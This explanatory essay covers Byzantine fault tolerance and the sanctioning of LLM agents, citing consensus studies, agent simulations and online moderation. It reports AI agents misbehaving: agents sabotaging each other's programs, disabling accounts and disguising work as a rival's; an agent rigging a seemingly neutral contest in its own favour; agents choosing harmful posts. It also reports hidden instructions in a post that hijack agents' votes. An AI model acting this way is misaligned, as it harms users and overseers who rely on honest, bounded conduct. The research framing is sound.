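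Byzantine fault tolerance is a system's ability to keep its honest agents in agreement even when other agents are Byzantine. A Byzantine agent may do anything, including lying, staying silent and coordinating with other faulty agents. The fault threshold, written f, is the largest number of Byzantine agents for which a protocol's guarantees hold.

### Three generals and one traitor

The name goes back to 1982, when Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, imagined an army camped around an enemy city. Its generals must agree on a plan but can communicate only by messenger, and some of them are traitors. In the basic version, a commander sends an order to his lieutenants, and a solution must meet two conditions:

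1. All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
2. If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order he sends.

Three generals can't meet both conditions if one of them may be a traitor. Suppose Lieutenant 1 receives the order "attack", while Lieutenant 2 tells him that the commander said "retreat". There are two possible explanations:

- The commander is loyal and Lieutenant 2 is lying. Lieutenant 1 must then attack to meet the second condition.
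- The commander is a traitor who sent the two lieutenants different orders, and Lieutenant 2 is telling the truth.

Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages in both cases, so he must attack in both. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must follow the order the commander gave him. So if the commander is the traitor, one loyal lieutenant attacks while the other retreats, which violates the first condition.

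A fourth general solves the problem. Each lieutenant passes on the order he received, then follows the majority of the three versions he has. If one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant still has two true versions and one false one. If the commander sends three different orders, the loyal lieutenants all end up with the same three and apply the same rule to them, so they reach the same decision.

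In general, n agents can tolerate f faulty ones only if

n ≥ 3f + 1.

A group of four agents can tolerate one faulty member, a group of ten can tolerate three, and a group of 100 can tolerate 33. To prove that smaller groups aren't enough, Lamport and colleagues suppose that 3f generals could cope with f traitors. Three generals could then each simulate f of them. A single traitor among the three would control only f simulated generals, so the three could cope with him, which is impossible. The same bound applies to approximate agreement, such as when generals only need to attack within ten minutes of each other.

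### How signatures and delays change the bound

The traitor succeeds because Lieutenant 1 can't check what the commander told Lieutenant 2. If the commander has to sign his orders and nobody can forge his signature, each lieutenant can show the other what he received. Two different orders with the same signature expose the commander, and both lieutenants can fall back on a default, such as retreating. With signatures, loyal generals can agree on an order no matter how many traitors there are.

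Signatures establish only what each agent said. If agents share signed votes and follow the majority, honest agents must still outnumber faulty ones for the honest votes to win.

This result also requires a known limit on how long messages take, so that an agent can tell when a message is missing. Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, worked out what happens without one:

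| Message delays | Agents needed without signatures | Agents needed with signatures |
|---|---|---|
| There is a known limit | 3f + 1 | No minimum |
| There is a limit, but it is unknown or holds only from some unknown moment | 3f + 1 | 3f + 1 |
| There is no limit | No number is enough | No number is enough |

The last row applies to protocols that make no random choices, where even one crashed agent can prevent a decision. The middle row is the most realistic for AI agents that communicate over the internet and may take minutes or hours to finish a task. Signatures don't usually reduce the number of honest agents a platform needs, but they help it prove misconduct.

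### Why seven signatures out of ten are enough

Suppose ten agents must record a verdict and up to three are faulty. An agent can't wait for more than seven replies, because the faulty agents may never answer. The protocol therefore accepts a verdict once seven agents have signed it. A group large enough to decide is called a quorum.

Any two groups of seven out of ten share at least 7 + 7 − 10 = 4 members. At most three of the four are faulty, so at least one is honest. An honest agent signs only one verdict in each case, so two contradictory verdicts can't both collect seven signatures.

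This argument fails if there is a fourth faulty agent. Three of the six honest agents might sign "remove" and the other three "keep". If the four faulty agents sign both, each verdict gets seven signatures. Some agents would then treat the accused as banned while others went on dealing with it.

The same calculation gives the general bound. A quorum has n − f members, so two quorums share at least n − 2f. This overlap is certain to include an honest agent only if n − 2f is greater than f, so n must be greater than 3f.

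### Agreement on a false verdict

The protocol ensures that honest agents record the same verdict, but it can't make the verdict correct. Lamport and colleagues noted that if a faulty sensor supplies a meaningless value, the protocol can only ensure that every working processor uses the same one. Likewise, if the honest agents on a marketing platform all mistake a truthful advertisement for a deceptive one, the protocol will record a false conviction.

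A platform should therefore keep the number of signatures needed to record the votes separate from the number of votes needed to convict. Suppose seven honest agents each judge correctly 80% of the time, independently of one another, and three faulty agents always vote for the wrong verdict. The protocol works perfectly in every row of this table:

| Votes needed to convict | Violators convicted | Innocent agents convicted |
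|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 85% | 42% |
| 6 of 10 | 58% | 15% |
| 7 of 10 | 21% | 3% |

Requiring seven votes protects innocent agents, but it lets the three faulty agents save a violator whenever one honest agent makes a mistake. No threshold works well here, so the platform would need more accurate agents or fewer faulty ones.

Agents that vote on one proposal at a time can also settle on a mediocre answer. Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, describe systems in which a leader proposes an answer and the others accept or reject it. In their example with seven agents, four votes are enough to accept such an answer even though other agents have better ones. They propose having a separate group of evaluators score every answer, then combining the scores with a geometric median, which a minority of extreme scores can't move very far. This protects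 against dishonest evaluators as long as most are honest.

### Shared models and fake identities

The threshold applies to the number of faulty agents, whatever the cause of their faults. If four of ten agents run on one model, a single flaw in that model can make all four faulty, which exceeds the threshold of three. For example, hidden instructions in a post could make all four sign whatever verdict the post's author wants, including two contradictory ones. The guarantee would then fail even if all four owners were honest.

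Suppose each agent has a 5% chance of failing in this way on a given case. If the ten agents fail independently, the chance that four or more fail together is about 0.1%. If four of them are copies that always fail together, the chance is at least 5%.

Limiting each model to three of the ten agents would require at least four models and would prevent a flaw in one model from causing more failures than the threshold allows. But if all three copies of a model failed, a single liar among the other seven agents would exceed the threshold. To survive both a shared flaw and an independent liar, the platform could allow only two agents per model, which would require at least five models. Even that assumes that different models fail independently, and the measured correlations between their errors make this doubtful.

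Castro and Liskov's *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* also assumes that machines fail independently, and notes that keeping failures independent under attack requires steps such as running a different implementation of the software on each machine. Lecture notes for the University of Utah's *CS6963 Distributed Systems* add different operating systems, passwords and administrators to the list. For AI agents, the list would also have to include different models, prompts and tools.

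In a Sybil attack, one party defeats the count more directly by joining under many names. Against 1,000 honest agents, 500 fake ones are enough to exceed the fault threshold, and about 2,000 would form a quorum alone. Launching another copy of an AI agent costs very little, so a platform that gives every account a vote can't rely on any threshold.

One remedy for fake identities is to tie each identity to something scarce, such as a verified company or a deposit. A company can still legitimately register many agents, so the platform should limit the votes of each owner as well as each model. A deposit makes fake identities expensive but gives rich owners more influence.

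### Can language models reach agreement?

The theorems show that a suitable protocol exists, but not that a group of LLMs will follow one if a prompt merely asks them to agree. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tests this with a game in which each agent starts with a random number from 0 to 50 and has no reason to prefer any particular number. In each round, every agent sends all the others a number and a short justification, then votes on whether to stop. The game ends when two-thirds vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. The agents succeed if the honest ones all hold the same number and at least one honest agent started with it.

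Of 600 runs without Byzantine agents, only 41.6% ended in valid consensus. The larger of the two models, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of its runs, and Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Groups of four succeeded in 46.6% of runs, and groups of 16 in 33.3%. Warning Qwen3-14B that Byzantine agents might be present lowered its success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, although none were.

With no faulty agents, ordinary software could have finished this task almost at once by having every agent adopt the lowest starting number. The low success rates therefore reflect how these models behave when left to negotiate, and are not evidence against consensus protocols.

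Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four Byzantine agents to groups of eight honest ones. The honest agents rarely settled on an invalid result, but they often failed to reach any result before time ran out. On a platform, a few disruptive agents could similarly keep a violator in place by preventing a verdict. The test probably understates the danger, because the Byzantine agents had to send everyone the same message and couldn't use a traitor's main tactic, which is to send different agents conflicting messages.

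In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) restored agreement in a similar game by adding a simple classical rule. If up to B agents may be Byzantine, the software removes the B highest and B lowest proposed numbers before showing the rest to an honest agent. With 15 honest agents running on the small model Llama 3.2 3B, this filter raised the agreement rate to about 100%. Without it, agreement often failed even when the number of Byzantine agents was within the classical bound.

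The operator doesn't need to know exactly how many agents are faulty. In one test of ten runs per setting, the filter always removed six numbers from each end:

| Byzantine agents | Agreement without the filter | Agreement with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 100% |
| 2 | 30% | 100% |
| 4 | 20% | 100% |

The filter also worked with more Byzantine agents than the classical bound allows. Anand and Pappas explain that exceeding the bound means only that some adversary could succeed. Their adversaries did not know about the filter and were told to push towards the ends of the range, where the filter removes values. Agents that proposed more moderate numbers might have evaded it. The method also needs values that can be ranked from lowest to highest, so it could help judges agree on the size of a fine but not on the written reasons for a verdict.

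### Success with six malicious agents out of seven

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that a group of seven agents can reach the right answer when six of them are malicious, whereas the classical bound for a group that size is two.

In their method, each agent gives an answer and a confidence level. Agents can adopt a more confident neighbour's answer, and the group then chooses the answer with the highest average confidence. In one version, the agents state their own confidence. In the other, a small classifier trained on examples labelled right or wrong estimates it from the model's internal activity. With the classifier, the group chose correctly every time on mathematics and safety questions. With stated confidence, it chose correctly on 90–100% of the mathematics questions but only 20–40% of the safety questions.

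The result doesn't contradict the theorem, because the experiment changed the problem in two ways. First, the agents could check the answers. An agent can work through a proposed solution to an arithmetic problem, but a lieutenant can't calculate whether his commander said "attack" or "retreat". One agent with a sound argument can therefore persuade six that are wrong.

Second, the "malicious" agents were weaker models, such as GPT-3.5-turbo alongside one GPT-4o mini, and weren't trying to deceive anyone. Zheng and colleagues picked ten questions per task that the stronger model tended to get right and the weaker one wrong. A Byzantine guarantee also has to hold against an agent that can do anything, including claim to be certain of a false answer.

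*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when adversaries give wrong answers and claim full confidence. It compares a method based on stated confidence with its own, in which each agent scores the answers it receives, so an adversary can't raise its score by claiming to be confident. The agent then discards up to a fixed number of answers that it rates below its own, and revises its answer.

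They also used newer models. In the first row of the table, the group had four GPT-5 agents, two GPT-4o agents and one adversary. In the second, it had four GPT-5.6 Sol agents and three adversaries. The figures show how often the majority of honest agents was right when every agent could talk to every other:

| Task | Method of Zheng and colleagues | Method of Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 30 commonsense questions | 16.7% | 83.3% |
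| HMMT-25 (competition mathematics) | 10.0% | 93.3% |

Every GPT-5.6 Sol agent had solved all the HMMT-25 problems before the discussion. Using a strong model therefore gave no protection when the method required agents to trust an adversary's confidence. Even with the better method, the agents were slightly less accurate after the discussion than they had been alone, so when one judge is already excellent, consulting others may only create a way to mislead it.

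Lee and colleagues tested one kind of adversary in groups of seven or nine agents. They note that an overconfident agent might discard correct answers. The answers to their tasks were also much easier to check than whether an advertisement is misleading.

A current model might well do better than Qwen3-14B at the number game, but no results seem to be available for GPT-5.6 Sol or any later model. A platform can already use ordinary software to exchange votes, count signatures and record the verdict, leaving only the judgment to the LLM. Each honest agent would then follow the protocol exactly, whatever its model wrote.

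### Signed contradictions as proof

Agents that sign their messages can also identify the culprit. If an agent sends a signed "remove" vote to one peer and a signed "keep" vote to another on the same question, the two messages are evidence against it that anyone holding both can check. Protocols that collect such evidence are called accountable.

Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, built a general system of this kind for computer networks:

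1. Each node, or participating computer, logs every message it sends or receives. Each entry contains a code calculated from that entry and all earlier ones, so changing an old entry changes every later code.
2. The node signs the latest code whenever it sends or acknowledges a message, which commits it to everything in the log so far.
3. Other nodes act as its witnesses. They collect the signed codes and request the log. If the node kept different logs for different partners, the codes won't fit into a single sequence.
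4. The witnesses run the logged inputs through a correct copy of the node's software. If the outputs differ from those in the log, they have proof of a fault.

A node that doesn't respond may only be slow, so the other nodes only suspect it and stop dealing with it until it answers. They expose a node as faulty only when they have proof. As long as the system's assumptions hold, no correct node is ever exposed, so the false positive rate for exposure is zero. None of the reporting mechanisms Ye and Steinhardt tested comes close to that rate.

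PeerReview also needs far fewer honest participants than a vote. It works if each faulty node has at least one honest witness, because a single witness with proof can convince everyone. If 30% of 1,000 nodes are faulty and each node has ten randomly chosen witnesses, the chance that a given node's witnesses are all faulty is 0.3¹⁰. The chance that this happens to at least one of the 1,000 nodes is about 0.6%. It could be much higher if the witnesses run on the same model and share a flaw.

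Replaying a log to check an agent works only if the same input always produces the same output, but an LLM's output is usually partly random. A platform could record the model's output as an input and replay only the ordinary software around it. It could then prove that an agent signed two verdicts or spent the same token twice, but not that the agent judged a case dishonestly.

PeerReview also cannot check facts from outside the system. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale. They also distinguish between following a protocol's rules and serving its purpose. If a shared storage service lets members contribute any amount of space, a member that contributes nothing has broken no rule. If a node misbehaves only towards an accomplice that conceals the misbehaviour, the honest nodes may have nothing to detect.

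Proof also arrives after the fault, too late to undo something like a cash withdrawal. It depends on witnesses doing the checking, which brings back the second-order free-rider problem. Diarra, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues (2014) designed *FullReview*, a later protocol specifically for networks with selfish nodes.

### Ethereum's penalties for failing together

The blockchain Ethereum combines proof of misconduct with financial penalties. Its validators vote on which blocks of transactions to add to a shared record. Each validator deposits money, called a stake, and its vote counts in proportion to that stake, so an attacker gains no voting power by splitting its money among fake identities. A block becomes permanent after two rounds of voting, each requiring two-thirds of the total stake. The first round makes the block "justified" and the second makes it "finalized".

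A validator that signs contradictory votes loses part of its stake and has to leave, a sanction known as slashing. The penalty grows with the number of validators slashed at around the same time. Apart from a small initial charge, the share of its stake that a validator loses is roughly

3 × the share of all stake slashed in the surrounding weeks, up to a maximum of 100%.

Each slashed validator loses about 3% of its deposit if the slashed validators hold 1% of the total stake, about 30% if they hold 10%, and all of it if they hold a third or more. A lone offender poses little danger to the network and may have made an honest configuration mistake, but validators with a third of the stake can break the network's guarantees by acting together.

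Ethereum also penalizes validators more heavily for being offline when many are offline at once. If so many are offline that the network can't finalize blocks, they lose stake at an increasing rate until the validators still voting hold two-thirds of the total stake again.

A platform for AI agents could adopt the same principle by increasing the penalty when many agents running on the same model commit the same provable violation. Owners would then have a reason to choose a less common model. But the penalty would be unfair if owners could not have known that a popular model had a flaw, or if only one model was good enough for the job.

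### When a majority of validators shared a bug

In February 2025, a software fault caused most validators to vote incorrectly on Holesky, a network that Ethereum's developers used to test changes without risking real money. Validators could choose among several transaction-checking programs written by different teams, so the effects of a bug in any one program should have been contained.

On 24 February, the developers activated an upgrade called Pectra. According to EthStaker's *Holesky invalid block 28 Feb 2025* (2025), three of the programs, Geth, Nethermind and Besu, lacked the correct address of the contract that receives validators' deposits. They accepted an invalid block, and the network split between them and two programs that worked correctly, Erigon and Reth. On Ethereum's website, the Geth team attributes its part in the incident to a failure to configure the deposit address for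 Holesky.

The faulty programs ran on so many validators that the invalid block won the required supermajority and became justified, so the protocol's rules favored the invalid chain over the correct minority's. Sigma Prime's *The Pectra Holesky Incident* reports that Lighthouse, the company's program for following the votes, ignored any block that didn't build on the justified one. Lighthouse therefore couldn't switch to the valid chain until the company added an option to reject the bad block by hand. EtherWorld's *Holesky Testnet Incident Postmortem Report* notes that the invalid chain was never finalized. Finalization would have made it even harder to abandon.

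The penalties also complicated the recovery. A validator that had voted for the invalid chain and then moved to the valid one could appear to contradict itself, and might be slashed for correcting its mistake. Operators normally use a database of past votes to prevent contradictory votes. EthStaker at first told them to keep this protection on because slashings were making the network less stable, but by 28 February it was telling them to remove it so they could rejoin the valid chain.

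Holesky's validators could not have corrected the error by voting, because the majority that made it also controlled the vote. People outside the protocol had to establish which chain was valid, repair the programs and persuade operators to restart them. Agents that enforce rules on one another would similarly need someone with the authority to reopen a properly signed verdict, and a rule that lets an agent openly withdraw its vote without being punished for contradicting itself.

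## Do sanctions change what agents do?

A verdict against a violator does nothing by itself. The platform still has to act on it in a way that reduces violations. Suppose a marketing agent invents a benefit for a skin cream. The platform has four basic options:

| Approach | What the platform does | When it works |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | It fines the agent afterwards, so that lying costs more than it earns. | The agent expects the fine and acts to avoid it. |
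| Incapacitation | It suspends or removes the agent. | No replacement does the same thing. |
| Restitution | It cancels the votes that the post won. | The platform can measure the gain and take it back. |
| Prevention | It blocks the post before any user sees it. | The platform can recognise the violation in advance. |

Only deterrence depends on how the agent responds. A person who pays a fine usually remembers it and wants to avoid another. An LLM agent acts on its training, instructions and memory, and a fine may change none of these.

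### A simulated town of ten agents

The dishonest host that upheld 55 false reports appeared in the last of four studies that Hyland-Wood and colleagues published together in November 2026. They rebuilt Emergence World, an earlier simulation in which a town of ten Grok agents died out within four days. In each game hour, every agent takes one turn and chooses from 39 tools, four of which are crimes: punching, intimidation, theft and arson. All ten agents ran on one Grok model, but each had its own profile. One agent, Anchor, was instructed in its profile to "manufacture productive conflict", including through "physical confrontations".

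The first study tested prevention by having software check each action before it took effect and refuse all four crimes. Agents made 87 attempts in three runs, 73 of them by Anchor, but no crime occurred. When agents signed every action but the software refused nothing, crime stayed at about the level of the unsigned baseline. In another version, which allowed a limited number of each crime, agents in one run used up their allowance of intimidation and moved on to punching, so a block has to cover every harmful action.

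The second study compared prevention with deterrence. Punching or intimidating someone now earned 80 points of Influence, which determined an agent's pay. Victims and witnesses could report a crime at the police station, and an upheld report cost the offender 210 points. In one version, reports succeeded about as often as police in New South Wales solve such crimes, for example 49% of the time for intimidation. In the other, the signed record proved every report of a real crime. The table adds up five runs of three game days each:

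| | No enforcement | Witness reports | Signed record | Crimes blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All crimes | 191 | 267 | 260 | 0 |
| Crimes by agents other than Anchor | 39 | 18 | 9 | 0 |
| Reports | 3 | 43 | 11 | 0 |
| Upheld reports | 0 | 17 | 11 | 0 |

Both versions of deterrence had more crime than the baseline. That doesn't show that punishment causes crime, because runs with identical rules varied widely. With the signed record, one run had 2 crimes and another had 123. Deterrence also had little chance to work, since agents reported only 16% of crimes in one version and 4% in the other. One agent, Anchor, accounts for the whole increase. The other nine committed fewer crimes under both versions of deterrence than in the baseline, as one would expect if sanctions, or just their announcement, deterred ordinary agents.

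Hyland-Wood and colleagues suspected that the walk to the police station discouraged reports, so in the third study they let agents report from anywhere. Agents then reported about a third of all crimes. In the version with a signed record, 92% of reports were proved, compared with 42% in the witness version. The signed-record version also had fewer crimes in four of five pairs of runs, and 118 crimes in total compared with 154. The study had no version without enforcement, so it can't show how much deterrence reduced crime overall.

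Anchor committed 233 of the 272 crimes in the third study and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one game hour, so offenders typically committed another crime on their next turn. The enforcement scheme never removed anyone, but removing Anchor at the start would have left only 39 crimes if the other agents had behaved the same way.

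Anchor's persistence is weaker evidence against deterrence than it looks, because Anchor still gained more from crime than it lost to sanctions. An offender that gains 80 points per crime and loses 210 when punished loses points overall only if it is punished for more than 80 ÷ 210, or 38%, of its crimes. Anchor was sanctioned for 23% of its crimes, so an agent that cared only about Influence would have carried on too. But a larger penalty might not have deterred Anchor either, because it may not have cared about Influence. When Hyland-Wood and colleagues switched off the effects of Influence in the second study, crime didn't clearly fall, and in its written reasoning Anchor treated a report as further conflict, not as a loss.

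### Attacks on reporters and a host that cheats

Offenders also committed crimes against agents that had successfully reported them. In the second study, there were 28 such crimes in the witness version and 33 in the signed-record version. In the third, there were 15 and 17. These counts don't establish revenge as the motive, because Anchor attacked so often that some of its victims would have been past reporters by chance, and 25 of the 33 crimes came from a single run. Either way, a fine doesn't protect reporters if it leaves the offender free to act. Blocking crimes avoids the problem because nobody has to report them.

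The fourth study divided the agents among three organisations, one of which hosted the platform. With an honest host, no crimes occurred in five runs, so a central guard worked as well as the shared record. When the host cheated, it let Anchor, its own agent, commit 71 crimes. Of the 42 complaints it rejected, 15 came from its own agents. With the shared record, the other two organisations refused 79 attempted crimes by the host's agents.

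The agents of the two honest organisations, who were the cheating host's victims, filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, although Hyland-Wood and colleagues had expected them to stop filing useless complaints or to retaliate. No agent proposed removing any of the host's agents. One possible reason is that every agent was told in its prompt that the record would prove any reported crime, which was untrue under the cheating host.

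With the shared record, every organisation except the actor's own must approve an action, which is a stricter condition than a Byzantine quorum. A single hostile organisation could therefore block any action that honest agents attempt. The study didn't test this weakness.

The four studies used a single model, three to five runs per condition, and one agent whose profile called for the behaviour that the town punished. Hyland-Wood and colleagues were also testing their own protocol. They registered their hypotheses in advance and published every run, which guards against selective reporting, but the test may still have favoured the protocol. When the software blocks all crimes, the absence of crime is a result of the software and is not evidence about the agents.

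### Sanctions on agents that nobody told to misbehave

Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *MemeEconomy*, tested ten models whose instructions didn't ask for conflict. Each agent chose memes to post on a simulated social media site and earned points, called karma, for popular ones. The prompt warned that the site might remove harmful memes. A harmful meme with a base score of b earned 6b if it stayed up and lost 4b if the site removed it, which happened 30% of the time. Its expected value in a suitable community was therefore

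0.7 × 6b − 0.3 × 4b = 3b,

half that of a harmless meme with the same base score. The agents didn't know these payoffs and seem to have assumed that provocative posts earn more.

In a tournament among the ten models, agents chose a harmful meme 63.3% of the time after a round in which the site had removed their post, and 34.5% of the time otherwise. Some of this gap would exist even if removals had no effect, because the agents that preferred harmful memes also tended to have more posts removed. Sakib and colleagues tested the effect more directly by raising the stated chance of removal from 30% to 50%. Harmful choices didn't fall, and without any pressure to earn they went from 30.3% to 36.4%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The agents did respond somewhat to risk, however. When the stated chance of removal was lowered to 20%, agents that had to reach an earnings target chose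 harmful memes 8 to 17 percentage points more often.

A rule that eliminated agents for missing the earnings target raised harmful choices from 29.6% to 38.8%, even when it was worded calmly. This suggests that a severe penalty for poor performance can outweigh a milder one for breaking the rules. It isn't evidence against removing violators, because the rule punished low earnings, not harmful posts.

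Fines worked in *Institutional AI*, where escalating penalties reduced severe collusion from 50% of runs to 5.6%. The firms in that experiment were told to maximise profit, which the fines reduced. Each firm also received a new notice in its prompt just before each round's decision, giving its current status, the penalties it faced and what it had to do to recover. After two rounds of improvement, a firm earned a credit that could lower its fine by one level. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the notices from that of the fines.

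### Taking back the gain

A sanction that undoes the violation can work even if the violator doesn't care about it. *Restitution Over Deterrence*, a 2026 ICML paper, tested this in a shared fishery. A single greedy outsider reduced the stock to zero within two or three rounds, and social pressure from the other LLM agents didn't stop it. When a majority vote could immediately return the outsider's catch to the water, results improved by a factor of 2.7 to 4.3 across four model families. Ejecting the outsider was less effective, as was returning the catch after a delay.

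The way fish reproduce may explain the difference. In the fishery that Ye and Steinhardt simulated, the number of fish added each round is

0.3 × stock × (1 − stock ÷ 3,000).

Ejecting an outsider who steals fish prevents the next theft, but the honest agents still bear the loss from the first. Suppose the lake holds 1,500 fish and an outsider takes 1,000. If the others return the catch at once, the lake gains 225 fish that round. If they eject the outsider but don't recover the catch, the remaining 500 fish add only 125, and the lake needs six rounds without any fishing to get back to 1,500.

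Two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, partly restrained the outsider just by talking to it. The vote was more dependable because it worked whether or not the outsider listened.

Restitution works better for fish and money, which can be returned, or votes, which a platform can cancel, than for misleading advertisements, because a platform can't easily undo what customers now believe. Restitution alone is also a weak deterrent. If the group recovers only half of what an outsider takes, the outsider keeps the other half and is never worse off for trying. A dishonest majority could also use the same vote to confiscate an honest agent's catch.

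### Contracts, mediators and courts

Other designs change the terms of the game before anyone acts. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several of them in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, two agents earn 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 3 and the other earns 0, so each agent earns more by defecting, whatever the other does.

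A contract can make cooperation the better choice by requiring a lone defector to transfer 2 points to its partner, which leaves the defector with 1 point and the cooperator with 2. Agents can also let a mediator play for them. The mediator cooperates if both agents delegate to it and defects if only one does, so an agent that delegates can't be exploited.

Tewolde and colleagues scaled the results so that 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates:

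| Arrangement | Average result for six LLMs |
|---|---|
| None | 0.07 |
| Reputation, with changing partners | 0.23–0.32 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 |
| Mediation | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.80 |

With reputation or repeated play, an agent can punish a defector only by refusing to cooperate with it later. The models used reputation poorly, cooperating less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history. A contract's payment is also a sanction, but the agents agree on it in advance and the system collects it automatically, so no agent has to volunteer to punish.

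*CoopEval* didn't include fines that agents impose on one another after a violation. Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, did, in a market of 18 agents running on DeepSeek-V3. Each agent produced one of three goods and needed the other two, and it could cheat by accepting a partner's goods and delivering nothing. After round 50, the researchers began adding agents that always cheat, until these made up 16 of the 34 traders. The table shows what honest agents earned on average:

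| Mechanism | Rounds 1–50, before the cheats joined | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Mediator that guarantees trades | 359 | 1,556 |
| Freedom to drop and add trading partners | 339 | 1,352 |
| Central regulator with escalating fines | 318 | 1,288 |
| Communication only | 318 | 1,209 |
| Contracts with a penalty for breach | 271 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 1,105 |
| Court that hears complaints | 206 | 852 |
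| Fines that agents impose at their own expense | 189 | 685 |

Peer fines did worst. An agent could spend 1 point to take 3 from another, and Ng and Shen blame the result on agents leaving others to pay for the fines. That can't be the whole explanation, because a market where nobody punished anyone should have done about as well as the one with communication only, and this one earned about 40% less even before the cheats joined. Each point spent on a fine destroys four points in total, so the agents may have punished too much, or the threat of fines may have discouraged trade.

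In the court, a victim lost 1 point for filing a complaint, then gained 3 points if it won or lost 2 more if it did not. Complaining was therefore worthwhile only if the chance of winning was above 60%.

Contracts performed much worse here than in *CoopEval*. A sanction agreed in advance can still fail if it makes honest trade too cumbersome, and for each contract one agent had to propose it and the other had to review and sign it. Agents could also trade without a contract, and Ng and Shen report that agents saw the penalty for breach as a risk. The market completed only 2,717 trades when contracts were available, against 12,563 with communication only, and agents broke 21% of the contracts that came due.

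The mediator, by contrast, was free and took a single step. If both traders used it, it exchanged the goods and neither could cheat. Ng and Shen tried to undermine it with hostile LLM agents. The most effective ones mentioned real trades alongside accusations about a partner's motives that nobody could check, and made many tempting offers that they never meant to honour. This reduced honest agents' earnings by 13%, to 1,350. Each of these results comes from a single run, so small differences between mechanisms may be due to chance. The mediator was an honest program, and a dishonest one could do as much damage as the cheating host in the simulated town.

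### When agents punish each other directly

In Anthropic's experiment, three copies of a model rewrote one program in different languages on a shared machine. Each copy was following its own user's instructions and none had broken a rule, but each mistook the others' changes for sabotage and had enough access to the machine to retaliate. The agents shut down each other's programs, disabled each other's accounts and disguised their own work as a rival's. There was no verifier to establish that the instructions conflicted, so each agent could take the others' self-defence as further proof of hostility.

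Anthropic ran 120 episodes of up to four hours with each model. Most of those with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking out the others or never ended. In some episodes, all but one agent gave up. Nearly all the Claude Mythos 5 episodes ended in a truce, but the Mythos models often locked out their rivals first and restored access later. Their greater ability made them both faster at using force and better at settling the dispute.

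The truces came after agents realised that the others had conflicting instructions. They apologised, removed their harmful code and asked for a human to decide. Some Mythos 5 agents instead agreed to a contest that the fastest version of the program would win. The agent working in the language Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour its own version. It won, and the losers stood down, abandoning what their users had asked for. Agents can agree on a procedure and respect its outcome, but one of them may have designed the procedure to favour itself.

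Direct sanctions between agents are dangerous because each agent is accuser, judge and enforcer in its own case. A platform can avoid this by letting agents report suspected violations but not lock each other out.

### What a sanction has to change

A fine reduces an agent's resources, so it can deter only an agent whose goal requires them. Fines changed the behavior of the profit-seeking firms in the simulated market but not that of Anchor, whose goal was conflict. An operator that knows an agent's instructions can choose a penalty that interferes with its goal, but on a platform with many owners those instructions are usually private.

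A sanction also has to be in the agent's memory or prompt to affect its next decision, because a fine doesn't change the model itself. A new copy of the agent starts with no record of the fine. Idowu and colleagues note that an agent that is still learning can receive a penalty as part of its training, which could change its behaviour more permanently. For agents whose training is over, compliance may last only as long as the sanction notices do. Yehia and colleagues point out that none of the enforcement studies they reviewed tested what happens when enforcement stops partway through.

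Restricting access works even on an agent that ignores fines. Idowu and colleagues suggest cutting off an offender's access to communication channels, shared memory or particular tools, with harsher restrictions for repeated violations. These restrictions are easier to reverse than removing the agent, and they let it continue doing honest work. In the simulated town, taking away Anchor's four crime tools would have stopped its crimes without silencing it.

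An agent's owner can rewrite its instructions or switch to another model, which a platform can't do. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde and colleagues simulated how switching could affect results, using a population in which users gradually move to the models that earn the most. With repeated play, the average result rose from 0.59 to 0.99, and with contracts from 0.80 to almost 1. With no mechanism, it fell from 0.07 to 0.02, because cooperative models lost out. No individual agent had to learn from a sanction, since users abandoned the models that did badly.

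That simulation assumes owners can see how each model performs and are free to switch. Fining an owner doesn't by itself make the agent more careful. Sakib and colleagues found that three models chose harmful memes 9 percentage points more often when advising a client than when investing for themselves. An owner that wants to avoid fines therefore has to tell its agent to avoid them and check that it complies.

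## What does online community moderation show?

The simulations of AI agents covered days or a few dozen rounds. Online communities have relied on peer enforcement for decades, and their opponents have had years to look for weaknesses. But most of their members are people, so some of their problems and safeguards don't apply to AI agents.

### Slashdot's two layers of moderators

Slashdot, a technology news site, let readers rate each other's comments, then let other readers rate the ratings. In 2003 it had about a third of a million visitors a day, and a typical story drew 257 comments. Every comment had a score from −1 to 5, usually starting at 1. Readers could hide comments below a score of their choice. A low score was therefore a mild sanction, because fewer people saw the comment but it stayed on the site.

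Slashdot users with enough karma, a reputation score, could receive five moderation points to use within three days. Each point raised or lowered a comment's score by 1, and the moderator had to give a reason, such as "Insightful" or "Troll". Meta-moderators then judged whether these decisions were fair, which helped the site exclude bad moderators. Paid editors had unlimited points but made only 2.4% of the moderation decisions.

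Lampe and Resnick (2004), in *Slash(dot) and Burn*, analysed two months of Slashdot logs covering 489,948 comments, 293,608 moderations and nearly 1.6 million reviews of moderations by meta-moderators. The meta-moderators agreed with the moderator in 92% of reviews. Agreement was 94% when the moderator had raised a score but only 77% when the moderator had lowered one. These figures measure consensus rather than accuracy, because the meta-moderators came from the same community and had no independent standard to check against. The 77% figure is more relevant to peer enforcement, because only lowering a score penalises anyone.

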